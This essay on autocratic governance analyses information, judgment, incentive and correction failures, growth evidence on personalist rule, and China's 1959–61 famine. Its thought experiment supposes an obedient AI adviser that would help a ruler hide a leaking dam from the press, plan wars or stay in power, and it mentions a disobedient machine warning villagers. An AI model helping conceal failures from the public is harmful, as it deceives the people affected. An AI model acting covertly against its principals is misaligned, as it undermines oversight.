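# Why autocracies govern badly: information, judgment, incentive and correction failures, and which of them an AI adviser could remove

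## The four failures and the imagined AI adviser

An autocracy is a state whose people have no regular way to replace the government by voting. Nearly half of the world's population lives under some form of non-democratic rule, according to Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*. Some autocracies have grown fast and run capable ministries, but as a group they tend to get worse results than their resources and talent would allow, especially where one person holds the power. We call this shortfall the competence penalty, meaning the part of a country's poor results that comes from how an autocracy informs itself and how it chooses, carries out and corrects its policies. How large the penalty is remains a hard question. Whether a ruler with a capable AI adviser would still govern badly depends on what causes it.

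Suppose a ruler orders a dam across a gorge where the rock on one side is porous and will eventually let water through. Any of the four failures would flood the valley. In an information failure, a geologist finds the bad rock, but the provincial governor wants the project and cuts the finding from the report, so the ruler never learns of it. In a judgment failure, the ruler gets the full finding but dismisses it because the last dam held and he thinks engineers are always timid. In an incentive failure, he orders the builders to seal the rock with cement, but their bonuses depend on finishing by the national holiday, so they apply only a thin layer. In a correction failure, the finished dam leaks visibly, but nobody can make the ruler drain the reservoir named after him.

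| Failure | What goes wrong | Test: would the outcome have changed if... |
|---|---|---|
| Information failure | Someone in the state knows the truth, but it does not reach the ruler, or reaches the ruler altered | ...the ruler had known it? |
| Judgment failure | The ruler has adequate information and still draws the wrong conclusion, or chooses badly by the ruler's own aims | ...the ruler had reasoned better from the same information? |
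| Incentive failure | Officials gain by doing something other than what the policy needs, even when the ruler is informed and the policy is sound | ...the officials had faced other rewards? |
| Correction failure | People know that a policy or ruler is failing, and nobody can force a change | ...someone could have overruled or replaced the ruler? |

The governor who hides the survey has a motive, so in a sense incentives cause this failure too. But the label depends on the remedy. If telling the ruler would have saved the dam, the failure is one of information, whatever the governor's motive. An incentive failure is one where the ruler knows about the problem and has ordered the right thing, but people still don't do it.

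One disaster can also pass several tests, or none. If the governor hid the survey and the ruler would have ignored it anyway, fixing either fault alone would change nothing. Such combinations of faults are probably normal. According to the abstract of *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, policies like Mao's Great Leap Forward typically involve both a leader's miscalculation and better-informed subordinates who have no chance to stop it.

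### Why subordinates shade what they report

Every ruler needs other people to find things out and get things done. This creates what economists call the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone (the agent) to act for you (the principal) when you cannot fully see what they know or do. Firms and democracies have this problem too, but Egorov and Sonin (2026) explain in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* that it is worse for an autocrat, because no court has the power to enforce a bargain between ruler and minister, and a ruler who has lost power cannot punish the minister who betrayed him.

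Autocrats therefore face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. An able minister is useful, but is also better at judging when a challenger is likely to win, and so when to change sides. The more frightened a ruler is, the more he prefers safe, mediocre ministers, so the people who are supposed to tell him what is going on are less able. Egorov and Sonin have a formal model of this trade-off, which bears on Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

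That account depends on a possible betrayal, but the one in Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) applies even in an ordinary workplace. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes the set-up plainly. A boss wants to know a number, such as the safe water level behind a dam. An employee can work to estimate it, and the harder he works, the smaller his error. The boss also has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward effort only by checking how close the employee's estimate is to the boss's own.

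Judging a worker by how close his estimate comes to the boss's own makes some sense. Both estimates scatter around the truth, so a careful worker will on average land nearer the boss's figure than a careless one. But a worker who learns what the boss thinks has a reason to distort his report. Suppose the engineer's survey points to 60 metres and he has gathered that the ruler believes in 100. Reporting 60 would make him look as if he had skipped the fieldwork, and reporting 85 would make him look diligent, so he shades his figure upward. The result mixes the engineer's knowledge with the ruler's prior opinion, but the ruler takes it for independent confirmation.

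Prendergast derived workers' tendency to conform from the firm's need to motivate them, without assuming malice or terror, and found losses even when workers do not mind risk. He also showed that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep its workers honest, and that the wish to conform is likely to lead to more centralized decisions.

Overcoming Bias raises a good objection to this model. The model implies that a boss should hide his opinion until the last possible moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually advertise theirs. They may want to display dominance, or have bosses of their own who will judge them by whether their staff agree. Dominance seems the better explanation for an autocrat, who has no boss but does have a coalition watching him for weakness.

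Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that the right contract can avoid the trade-off between hard work and truthful reports. But the contract works only if the engineer believes, when he brings bad news, that he will be rewarded for honesty. In *Authoritarian Institutions*, Egorov and Sonin stress that rulers under few constraints have the most trouble making binding promises. Setting ministers against each other doesn't reliably help either. Cummins and Nyman (2013) found that competition between employees can turn them into yes-men, and that individual pay contracts ease the problem.

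### Why the ruler cannot simply ask the public

A ruler who distrusts his officials might try to learn directly what the public thinks. The economist Ronald Wintrobe explained why this goes wrong in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), using the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had, dinner guests begged him to sing, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened. A ruler with the power to demand applause can't tell from it what people really think. As he represses people more, they hide their views more, so he is less able to tell support from fear and has more reason to be afraid.

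Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, turned this into a small model. A popular ruler always sees public support. An unpopular one sees it with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the ruler starts out thinking he is popular with probability *p*, then after watching a cheering crowd he should believe it with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

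Suppose *p* is 30%. Under mild repression, with *q* at 10%, the cheers should raise his confidence to about 81%. Under heavy repression, with *q* at 90%, they should raise it only to about 32%, so he learns almost nothing from them.

The same model qualifies Wintrobe's conclusion. Repression also makes it easier to deploy the security forces, so a very repressive ruler can mobilize them against a threat that may not exist, and survive. In the least repressive regimes, public support is mostly sincere and the dilemma disappears. The danger is at intermediate levels of repression, where a ruler may gamble that the support is real. Gehlbach and colleagues place Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania there. He stepped onto a balcony in December 1989 expecting cheers, was jeered, and was dead within four days. The journal version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), adds that managed elections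 can soften the dilemma by releasing some discontent in a controlled way, which can allow more repression.

So "more repression, less security" is too simple. But the informational half of Wintrobe's point still holds, and it matters for any clever adviser because the formula already assumes perfect reasoning. A machine with the same starting beliefs, given the same evidence from the same frightened crowd, also arrives at 32%.

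Dictators choose some of their ignorance. A free press would give a ruler better evidence, but as Egorov and Sonin point out, it would also show citizens his mistakes and each other's anger. Secret services can report to him in private, but he then has to share power with them. In 2009, Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that dictatorships with more oil tend to have less media freedom, a pattern that doesn't appear among democracies. Their explanation is that a ruler with oil money can get by with poor information, while a poorer one needs the press to keep his bureaucrats working.

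### When the facts are on the table

Intelligent people with good information can still make bad decisions. A cabinet can talk itself into building a bad dam, for example, even when it has the survey. Bénabou's *Groupthink* uses a model of collective denial to show that wishful thinking is contagious when it harms others. Roughly, if my colleagues press on with a doomed project, my own prospects get worse, which makes the truth more painful to face, so I avoid it too.

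What happens next depends on whether anyone can stop the ruler. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) asked why some autocracies perform well. They argue that good policy lasts where the "selectorate", the group whose support keeps the leader in office, removes leaders who perform badly. The selectorate will do so only if its own hold on power does not depend too heavily on the leader. This is the practical difference between an institutionalized autocracy, in which a party, junta, legislature or royal council can constrain the leader, and a personalist one, in which one person or a very small group holds power.

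The old Chinese name for this trouble is the "bad emperor" problem. After the Cultural Revolution, the Communist Party adopted succession rules that brought turnover at the top every ten years. Fukuyama wrote *China's 'bad emperor' returns* because the party had just abandoned those rules, which he credits with bringing in new ideas and, to some degree, holding earlier leaders to account.

### What the AI adviser is

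The AI adviser is imaginary, and the assumptions about it are generous. It reasons at least as well as the best human experts in any field the ruler needs, from hydrology to monetary policy. It has no aims of its own and does what the ruler asks. It has no post to lose and no governor to please, so Prendergast's mechanism does not apply to it. If the ruler wants the truth about the rock, the adviser gives him its best estimate, but it will also write a speech praising the dam if he asks for one, and it will not secretly warn the village.

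Obedience is a large assumption. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that machines can only simulate political loyalty and that regimes will be unable to punish autonomous systems as they punish people. Real AI advice can also be politically biased, which Egorov and Sonin model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026). It still makes sense to grant the assumption, because a flawed adviser probably will not fix failures that a perfect one could not. One exception is that a disobedient machine might warn the village.

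The adviser has only the information that someone gives it or that it can observe, and in an autocracy this is its greatest weakness. It can read every ministry's files, including those that officials have doctored. It may catch a lie by comparing sources, such as when a province reports a record harvest but its railways carry no grain, but spotting a false number is easier than recovering the true one. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a paper on a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in which people under repression change their behaviour, so the data they leave behind hold less useful information and an AI trained on those data performs worse. The paper is about AI as a tool of control, but its argument seems to apply to advice with little change.

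A machine could also do more than advise. It could monitor the boreholes with its own sensors, or replace officials and run the cement pumps itself. Much of the optimism about AI and autocracy shifts from the first role to the other two. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* raises the possibility that automated surveillance might shrink the principal-agent problem, because the government would rely less on people with incentives of their own. But Anastasopoulos and Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that any system for predicting threats needs a threshold for raising the alarm. A low threshold leads the government to repress harmless people and provokes a backlash, while a high one lets real threats through. The same trade-off would apply to a machine that looked for dishonest officials.

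### Error and bad aims

So far we have assumed that the ruler wants the dam to stand. Many rulers care more about something else, usually staying in power, and a policy that ruins the country may serve that aim well.

In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoğlu and Robinson (2012) make this point against what they call the ignorance hypothesis, the idea that poor countries are poor because their rulers do not know which policies work. Their main example is Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah, its first leader after independence. His government planned a footwear factory that would have needed hides hauled over 500 miles south to a tannery, leather hauled some 200 miles back north, and shoes sent another 200 miles south to the main market. It put a mango cannery in an area that grew no mangoes and planned for it to produce more than the whole world demanded. Nkrumah had expert advisers. The British economist Tony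 Killick worked for his government and recorded the problems in detail, and Sir Arthur Lewis, a Nobel laureate, had advised him and knew the policies were bad. Acemoğlu and Robinson argue that Nkrumah needed the projects to buy political support.

Their companion case is Kofi Busia, Ghana's prime minister, who did take the economists' advice. In December 1971 he signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund that included a massive devaluation. Riots followed, the army overthrew him, and the new ruler promptly reversed the devaluation. Busia led a democratic government, so autocrats aren't the only rulers who face this pressure, but any dictator could have learned from his fall that following economists' advice can be dangerous.

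The ignorance hypothesis may still be partly right. Acemoğlu and Robinson themselves accept that some leaders have adopted disastrous policies by mistake. They also argue that if ignorance were the problem, well-meaning leaders would soon learn what works. That argument is weak for autocracies, because learning requires honest reports of the results, which autocrats often lack. Rulers' aims are also hard to infer from their actions. A mango cannery without mangoes could be patronage, a mistake, or a mistake that survived because it was useful as patronage.

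Judgment failure is measured against the ruler's own aims, so a ruler who knowingly trades growth for political survival, and stays in power, has made no error for an adviser to fix. If anything has failed, it is correction, because the people the policy hurts cannot overrule him. An obedient adviser might find him a cheaper way to buy the same support, which could mean fewer wasteful canneries and a longer stay in office. Purely technical advice has a related weakness, because removing a market failure can shift the later balance of political power and leave the economy worse off, as Acemoglu and Robinson warn in *Economics versus Politics* (2013).

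### The question for each case

For any historical disaster, we should ask what the AI adviser would have needed, what it would have changed, and what problems would have remained. The dam is an easy case to start with.

The adviser would have needed to see the survey that the governor hid. From the governor's clean summary alone, it might still notice that the drilling logs were missing and tell the ruler to send for them, which helps if the logs still exist. When the ruler dismissed the warning, the adviser needed only his attention, and whether he would have listened depends on him. The adviser could redesign the builders' bonus by tying it to a pressure test of the sealed rock instead of the finishing date. Somebody would then have to run the test honestly, and to check that they did, the ruler would need a machine that monitors people rather than one that advises him.

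The adviser could tell the ruler again that the dam is leaking, which he already knows. If he instead asked how to keep the leak out of the newspapers, it would help him do that.

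## How large the penalty is and why it cannot simply be divided by four

Nobody can observe the competence penalty directly, so economists compare how fast incomes grow under different kinds of government. Growth is a rough measure of the penalty because it also depends on oil prices, neighbours' wars and luck. A ruler can also lower growth by neglecting schools on purpose, not just by miscalculating.

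*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu 2025, revised January 2026) provides the most useful recent estimates. Across 176 countries between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4% in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies and 1.37% in personalist autocracies. On these averages, almost all of the growth penalty comes from one-person rule rather than from autocracy as such. The gap between the two kinds of autocracy is a little under one percentage point. An extra full point of growth each year would make a country 64% richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been.

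### From averages to causes

The averages do not show that personal rule causes slow growth. Strongmen may do well in countries that were already failing, and many regimes change during a slump. Blattman and colleagues therefore compare each country with itself over time, using data from 1960 to 2010. Their model, slightly simplified, is

income this year = *a* × autocracy + *b* × personalist autocracy + effects of income in each of the last four years + country effect + year effect + error

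Income means the logarithm of GDP per head. "Autocracy" equals 1 in any autocracy and 0 in a democracy, while "personalist autocracy" equals 1 only in a personalist one. So *a* compares institutionalized autocracies with democracies, and *b* is the additional penalty for personal rule. The country effect absorbs a country's permanent features, such as geography. The year effect absorbs worldwide shocks, and the four past years of income absorb the slump that often comes before a change of regime.

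Interpreting *b* as a causal effect assumes that, once the model has allowed for all this, nothing else that affects income coincides with the change of regime. That assumption could easily be false. For example, officers might seize power because they see a crisis coming that has not yet reached the GDP figures, and *b* would then include the crisis's effect on income as well as the coup's.

Blattman and colleagues first treated autocracy as a single category and coded it in eight common ways. With five of them, a move to autocracy was associated with a 0.5% to 0.8% fall in GDP in the first year. With the other three, they found no clear effect. They then split autocracies into personalist and institutionalized ones, using six measures of personalism.

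| Measure of personalism | What it tracks | First-year GDP, personalist against institutionalized autocracy | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation | Offices the ruler and his family hold, and his freedom from party and army | −1.0% or −1.1%, depending on the coding of autocracy | Yes |
| Veto players | Branches of government that can block a change of policy | −0.9% | Yes |
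| Regime category | Sorting of whole regimes into personalist, military, party or monarchy | −0.6% | No |
| Latent personalism | The ruler's hold over security forces, party and army | +0.1% | No |
| Executive constraints | Formal limits on the chief executive | +0.1% | No |
| Presidentialism | Concentration of power in the executive, mostly by legal tests | +0.2% | No |

They conclude that wherever a penalty for autocracy appears, it falls on personalist regimes, but four of the six measures show no clear penalty. The Becker Friedman Institute also says in its brief on the paper that the result depends on the measure. With presidentialism as the measure and some later releases of the GDP data, personalist autocracies even grow faster than institutionalized ones.

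Part of the trouble is that the measures barely agree with each other. Most of the correlations between them are around 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and they disagree on whether Mao's China was personalist. A measure that misclassifies Mao's China will probably miss much of the effect of personal rule. The power-consolidation measure was designed for autocracies, but so were the regime categories and latent personalism. That leaves no neutral reason to discard the weaker results.

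In the main results, institutionalized autocracies never differed clearly from democracies, though they did worse in a few further checks, mainly when personalism was measured by presidentialism. Even the main results don't show that the two do equally well. With the power-consolidation measure, the margin of error in the first year runs from about 0.65% worse to 0.7% better, so a fair-sized penalty is still possible.

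All these effects are for the first year. Because each year's income carries over into the next, the loss should build up for as long as personal rule lasts, but Blattman and colleagues do not calculate a long-run total, and the 64% is only an illustration. When they used the growth rate as the outcome, the measures that had shown a penalty showed one of 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points a year. Personal rule plausibly reduces annual growth by between zero and about one percentage point, with the higher end more likely where the ruler has visibly taken over the party, the army and the top offices.

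Dividing countries into democracies and autocracies hides hybrid regimes, which hold real but unfair elections. *The Political U* (2026), which covers about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, estimates that hybrid regimes have about 20% lower GDP per head than either democracies or full autocracies. Hybrid regimes and personalist rule can both carry a penalty. In one of their checks, Blattman and colleagues found that full autocracies did better than hybrid regimes and that personalist rule still carried a penalty of about 0.9%.

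### Which losses better advice could reach

Blattman and colleagues also examined how personal rule might slow growth. With the power-consolidation measure, private investment under personal rule was about 4% lower in the first year than in institutionalized autocracies, while public investment was not lower. The chance of riots in a given year was about 9 percentage points higher, against an average of 25%. With the veto-player measure, personal rule was instead linked to fewer children in school, higher child mortality, less tax revenue, a weaker state and more civil war. With both measures, it was linked to lower total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Neither measure showed a reliable link with inflation crises, trade or market reforms.

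None of these outcomes measures how well informed the ruler was. The paper lists ignorance, mediocre ministers and ill-conceived projects among the reasons to expect a penalty, but it does not test them separately. Dividing the losses into those an AI adviser could prevent and those it could not is therefore a matter of argument.

An AI adviser probably could do little to increase private investment. An investor wants to know that the ruler will not seize the factory once it is built. The adviser can explain to the ruler that seizing one factory deters other investors, and he may agree, but next year he may need the money, and the investor knows this. In a news item from the Harris School of Public Policy (2025), Gehlbach says that a government's ability to make credible commitments matters most, more than whether it is a democracy. A party or legislature that can punish the ruler makes his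 promise more credible, which advice to him alone cannot do.

Public goods are a mixed case. A ruler who depends on a few hundred people can keep them loyal more cheaply with contracts and villas than with good schools for everybody, so neglecting schools is not a mistake by his own aims. If he does want schools, the adviser could help him get better ones for the same money.

Wars can also result from either bad judgment or bad incentives. When rulers attack because they badly misread how the other side will resist, good advice could prevent a disaster. But some rulers attack because they gain glory from a war while other people die in it, and an obedient adviser would help them plan it better.

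That leaves productivity, where advice seems likely to help most. Projects like Ghana's mango cannery, which had no supply of mangoes, lower productivity. But economists calculate total factor productivity as the remainder after subtracting what labour and capital explain, so the productivity gap reflects corruption, fear and fighting as well as bad decisions.

### How much depends on who rules

If one person's decisions matter so much in a personalist autocracy, growth should change when the leader changes. But leaders often fall because the economy is doing badly, so *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) looked only at leaders who died in office from illness or accident, since the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy. It compared growth in the five years before and the five years after each of 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000.

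Growth jumps around anyway, so some change is to be expected even if leaders are irrelevant. The variance of the change, meaning how widely it scatters, should be

2σ²/*T* + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the ordinary year-to-year noise in growth, *T* is five years, ρ is how alike successive leaders are, and θ is what one standard deviation of leader quality adds to growth. (One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average leader and one who is better than five out of six leaders.) If leaders do not matter, θ is zero and only the noise term remains. The actual scatter around the deaths was 31% larger than the noise term. With σ at about 6 percentage points, and assuming no correlation between successive leaders (ρ = 0), θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

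Among autocrats, θ was 2.1 points. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies. The effects among autocrats were strongest in countries without political parties or without a legislature, and they disappeared where parties existed. China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, its first president, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died.

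The 2.1 points reflect a change in everything about a ruler, including his aims, his friends and his nerve as well as his judgment. An AI adviser would leave his aims alone, so the figure cannot be taken as the value of good judgment, or as the gain an adviser could bring. Jones and Olken also found that the mean change in growth after a leader's death was −0.1 points across all 57 cases, so successors were about as likely to be worse as better. Replacing rulers at random therefore does not raise growth on average, and a means of correction is useful only if it tends to remove the bad ones.

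It is hard to tell which leaders are bad. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimates how much each national leader since 1950 contributed to economic growth. It takes growth during the leader's time in office, subtracts the region's growth in the same years, adjusts for how the country did under other leaders, and shrinks the result towards zero according to how noisy the data are. Of the 646 leaders who had served at least three years, only 44 had an effect distinguishable from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked highest, and Idi Amin and Mobutu Sese Seko were among the worst. Deng Xiaoping, whom many people would have put first, was not among the 44.

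Autocrats did not dominate the list either. Leaders of established democracies made up 27% of the sample and 16 of the 44 names. Most of the apparent conflict with Jones and Olken arises because they asked whether leaders matter as a group, while Easterly and Pennings asked which individuals did. Easterly and Pennings also found a slightly wider spread of leader quality in autocracies and transition countries (a standard deviation of 1.35 points, against 1.04 in established democracies), though the difference was not statistically clear. Yearly noise was almost twice as large there, at 5.0 points against 2.6, which makes an individual leader's effect hard to detect. The two papers still disagree about democracies, where Easterly and Pennings think leaders matter too.

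Average growth during a leader's tenure is a poor measure of the leader's quality. Easterly and Pennings tested it in simulations where they knew each leader's true quality. The typical error was 3.2 points, more than twice the error from assuming that all leaders are the same. A party committee deciding whether to drop its leader has the same noisy growth figures, and so would an AI adviser. The adviser would do better to ask whether particular policies worked.

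### More disasters, and doubtful figures

Growth also varies more among autocracies than among democracies, which averages don't show. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes* (Knutsen 2018) uses data going back to 1789 and treats each country's decade as one observation. Growth averaged 1.0% a year in autocratic decades and 2.4% in democratic ones. That gap is a poor estimate of the penalty, because few countries were democracies in the slow-growing early nineteenth century. The spread is more informative, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points for autocracies and 2.1 for democracies. In the worst 5% of autocratic decades, the economy shrank by at least 2.7% a year, enough to lose about a quarter of its output in ten years. In the worst 5% of democratic decades, it shrank by at least 0.5% a year.

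Autocracies also have the fastest growth on record, so their growth rates are spread toward the high end as well as the low end. Some of this spread comes from the kind of country that tends to be autocratic. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself over time, the link between autocracy and unsteady growth weakened, and with his simpler measure of democracy it was no longer statistically clear. Still, a change from democracy to autocracy was associated with a rise of about 5 percentage points in the chance of a shrinking economy five years later, a chance that is normally 34%.

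Knutsen's long-run data partly support the idea that institutions protect autocracies from their rulers. Single-party regimes grew about one percentage point a year faster than personalist ones, and moving from the weakest to the strongest party organization was associated with 1.8 points more growth. But legislatures with more power over the ruler were associated with slightly lower growth, if anything, and the size of the group supporting the regime made no clear difference. The evidence is therefore strongest for organized parties, and it doesn't show that every constraint on a ruler helps.

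In any large group of leaders, some will preside over fast growth by luck alone. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) tested whether the growth miracles that supporters of strong rule usually cite are more common than luck would produce, using data on 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Autocrats with unusually good growth turned up about as often as expected by chance, while those with unusually bad growth turned up more often. Growth fell after the bad autocrats took office, but under the apparently good ones it was no better than it had already been.

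There are reasons to discount this a little. A bad autocrat may take over just as a civil war starts, and a before-and-after comparison will then include the war's effects in his record. Easterly and Pennings' list is also much more even, with 15 leaders of autocracies and transition countries who raised growth and 13 who lowered it. The finding that autocracies have more than their share of very bad decades still seems solid. If those decades account for most of the penalty, an adviser who prevented one catastrophe would be worth more than one who slightly improved a thousand routine decisions.

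All of this relies on GDP figures that governments help to produce, and an autocrat's statisticians have the same reasons to please him as his engineers do. The economist Luis Martínez compared reported GDP with satellite measurements of light at night, which a ministry cannot easily edit. According to Easterly and Pennings, he found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. If he is right, autocracies as a whole do worse than the official numbers suggest, and the good record of institutionalized autocracies might partly reflect overstated figures.

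The penalty could be an illusion if personalist regimes understated their GDP relative to institutionalized autocracies. Blattman and colleagues checked this with the same lights data and found no consistent sign of it. They also found no clear overstatement by institutionalized autocracies, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out. The choice of data matters more for individual leaders. When Easterly and Pennings switched to other growth series, the list of leaders with detectable effects often changed.

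### Why the shares do not add up

Even if better data showed that the penalty was exactly one point of growth, we could not divide that point into separate shares for failures of information, judgment, incentive and correction, and then credit an AI adviser with removing the first two. A small example with invented numbers shows why.

Say that a policy succeeds only if three things go right. The ruler must have the facts (chance 0.6), must choose well given the facts (0.7), and must have officials who carry the choice out properly (0.7). If the three are independent, the chance of success is

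0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.294

If an adviser raises the chance of good information to 0.95 and changes nothing else, success rises to 0.466, a gain of about 0.17. If it raises only the chance of good judgment to 0.95, success rises to 0.399, a gain of about 0.11. Raising both brings success to 0.632, a gain of about 0.34, which exceeds the 0.28 sum of the separate gains. The extra gain comes from decisions where the ruler was both misinformed and about to choose badly, so fixing only one fault would not have helped.

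The value of better judgment therefore depends on what has already improved. It adds 0.11 if it comes first and 0.17 if it comes after better information. A ruler who hires a brilliant adviser but gives him doctored files will see little benefit, and may conclude that advisers are useless.

Explaining the whole shortfall is even harder, because two correct calculations give different totals and neither matches it. Policies fail 70.6% of the time in this example. Perfect information would lower that rate by 19.6 percentage points, and perfect judgment or perfect execution would each lower it by 12.6. These reductions add up to 44.8 points, which leaves more than a third of the failures unexplained. The other method starts with no faults and introduces each one alone. Bad information then raises the failure rate by 40 points and each of the other two faults raises it by 30, for a total of 100,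 far more than the 70.6 points to be explained.

Correction failure does not fit into the multiplication at all, because it does not make a decision go wrong. It makes a wrong decision last. If *p* is the chance of success and *D* is the number of years that an error survives, then the expected number of bad years per decision is

(1 − *p*) × *D*

The adviser works on *p*, and a parliament or party committee that can reverse the ruler works on *D*.

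| Expected bad years per decision | Errors last 10 years | Errors last 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the adviser | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| With the adviser | 3.7 | 0.7 |

With these numbers, a state with mediocre information and judgment that corrects its mistakes after two years does much better than one with an excellent adviser that takes ten. An institution helps more than the adviser if it cuts the life of a mistake from ten years to less than about 5.2 years, the break-even point.

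The figure of 5.2 applies only to this example. Different starting chances would change it, and the assumption that the adviser reaches 0.95 on information is very optimistic, because the adviser depends on people who may be lying. The faults are also unlikely to be independent. A frightened ruler picks weaker ministers, hears less truth from them and listens less. The faults then cluster in the same decisions, and repairing only one of them helps less than the multiplication suggests.

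In the example, every mistake is also equally bad, whereas Knutsen's figures suggest that a few terrible ones do much of the damage. Some of those, such as a lost war or a famine, do their harm within a year or two, so being able to reverse a policy after two years helps little, and getting the decision right in the first place matters far more. Correction matters more for slow mistakes, such as a bad exchange-rate policy or a useless canal.

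Also, *p* and *D* are not really separate. A ruler with honest reports may notice sooner that a policy is failing and drop it himself, so the adviser could shorten errors as well as prevent them. The adviser could also lengthen errors by helping him stay in power despite the consequences. Institutions that can reverse bad policies can also reverse good ones, a loss the example leaves out.

Finally, poor execution sometimes helps the country, but the multiplication counts it only as a loss. When an order is ruinous, officials who carry it out slowly limit the damage, and an adviser that taught the ruler to make them obey would do harm unless it had also talked him out of the order.

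## China's famine of 1959–61

More people starved in China between 1959 and 1961 than in any other famine on record. Grain harvests fell by 15% in 1959 and by another 16% in 1960, while the government kept taking grain from the villages and selling some of it abroad. Economists have quantified several of the causes from surviving records. Historians still disagree about what Mao Zedong, China's ruler, knew at the time. Whether a better adviser could have helped depends largely on what Mao knew.

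Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. The low figure comes from the demographer Ansley Coale and the high one from the historian Frank Dikötter, with Judith Banister's 30 million in between. Nobody counted the dead properly at the time, so researchers have to estimate both how many people died and how many would have died anyway. Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, produce a total near the bottom of the range. They estimate under one million deaths in 1958, 4.08 million in 1959, 10.12 million in 1960 and 2.12 million in 1961. More than half of these deaths came in 1960, after China's leaders had quarrelled over the policy that caused them.

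### From the Great Leap to the retreat

Until 1958 Zhou Enlai, the premier, and Chen Yun, a senior economic planner, resisted Mao's plans for rapid industrialization and could slow him down. Fan and colleagues describe how Mao overcame this resistance. In November 1957 he announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years, and at a series of party conferences in 1958 he attacked Zhou and Chen as "rightist" conservatives until both confessed to mistakes. Some cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter, rose to the Politburo, the party's top body. So the group that might have disciplined Mao, which Besley and Kudamatsu call the selectorate, lost its power to restrain him just as the policy was starting.

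The policy was the Great Leap Forward. Mao and his planners believed that merging small farms into huge communes would make farming so productive that they could move millions of peasants into industry and still collect more grain. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang, 2001) reports that the government recruited 16.4 million rural workers to the cities in 1958, about twice the 1957 industrial workforce. Millions more stayed in the countryside but made iron and steel. Those who still farmed worked under constant supervision, ate in communal kitchens and earned nothing extra for working harder.

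Officials then competed to report impossible harvests, much as Soviet factory managers padded their output figures. On 8 June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, or 45 kilograms on every square metre. All 22 provinces in Fan and colleagues' data exaggerated their 1958 harvests. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, while Shandong reported four times what it had grown. Together they reported about 417 million tonnes but had grown about 186 million.

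The leadership soon worried about what to do with the surplus. Mao proposed sowing less grain, and the area sown shrank from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. The 1959 harvest was 15% smaller than the year before, but the state took at least a tenth more grain than in 1958, and net exports reached a record 4.16 million tonnes. By the calorie figures Meng and colleagues use, the exported grain could have fed roughly 50 million people a bare survival ration for a year.

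Mao tried once to curb the Leap's abuses before the worst of the famine. *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (Bernstein, 2006) reports that in late autumn 1958 he strongly condemned working peasants to exhaustion without enough food or rest, which had already led to starvation and deaths. He identified the pressure on officials to prove that they were not rightists as a major cause and demanded remedies, but he would not give up the Leap itself.

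In July 1959 China's leaders met at Lushan. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote Mao a letter criticizing the radicalism of the Leap and the false harvest figures, though he did not mention famine. Mao treated the letter as an attack and purged Peng. Mao then revived the Leap and launched a harsh new campaign against rightists. Frightened officials kept reporting large harvests and hid the deaths. In Xinyang, a prefecture of Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960, while local leaders stopped refugees from leaving. According to Fan and colleagues, Mao first learned of the Xinyang deaths on 24 October 1960.

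Meng and colleagues think the government began to respond systematically in the summer of 1960. Fan and colleagues date the response to early 1961, when Liu Shaoqi, the second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home district in Hunan and saw the hunger. The government sent workers back to the villages, took less grain, let households cook for themselves again and began importing large amounts of grain. Deaths fell sharply in 1961. At a meeting of seven thousand officials in 1962, Mao faced unprecedented criticism, and Liu largely sidelined him afterwards. Mao removed Liu a few years later, in the Cultural Revolution.

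### What caused the deaths

Some studies explain the fall in the harvest and others explain the deaths. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005), a study of the harvest, attributes 61% of the fall in output to the policies of moving resources from farming to industry and taking too much grain from peasants. Taking too much grain reduces the next harvest because it leaves peasants too weak from hunger to work properly.

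The 2001 paper by An and colleagues, an earlier version of the same study, gives a more detailed breakdown. They used differences between provinces and years to estimate how much the harvest depended on labour, land, weather, modern inputs and the workers' nutrition, then calculated how much each had contributed to the collapse. Taking too much grain accounted for 51.7%, moving resources to industry for 28.6%, communal dining for 17.5% and weather for 16.2%. Greater use of modern inputs offset 15.8%. The first two policies together accounted for 80% in this version and 61% in the published one, so neither figure can be very precise. But even 61% is hard to reconcile with the government's explanation, which was mainly bad weather.

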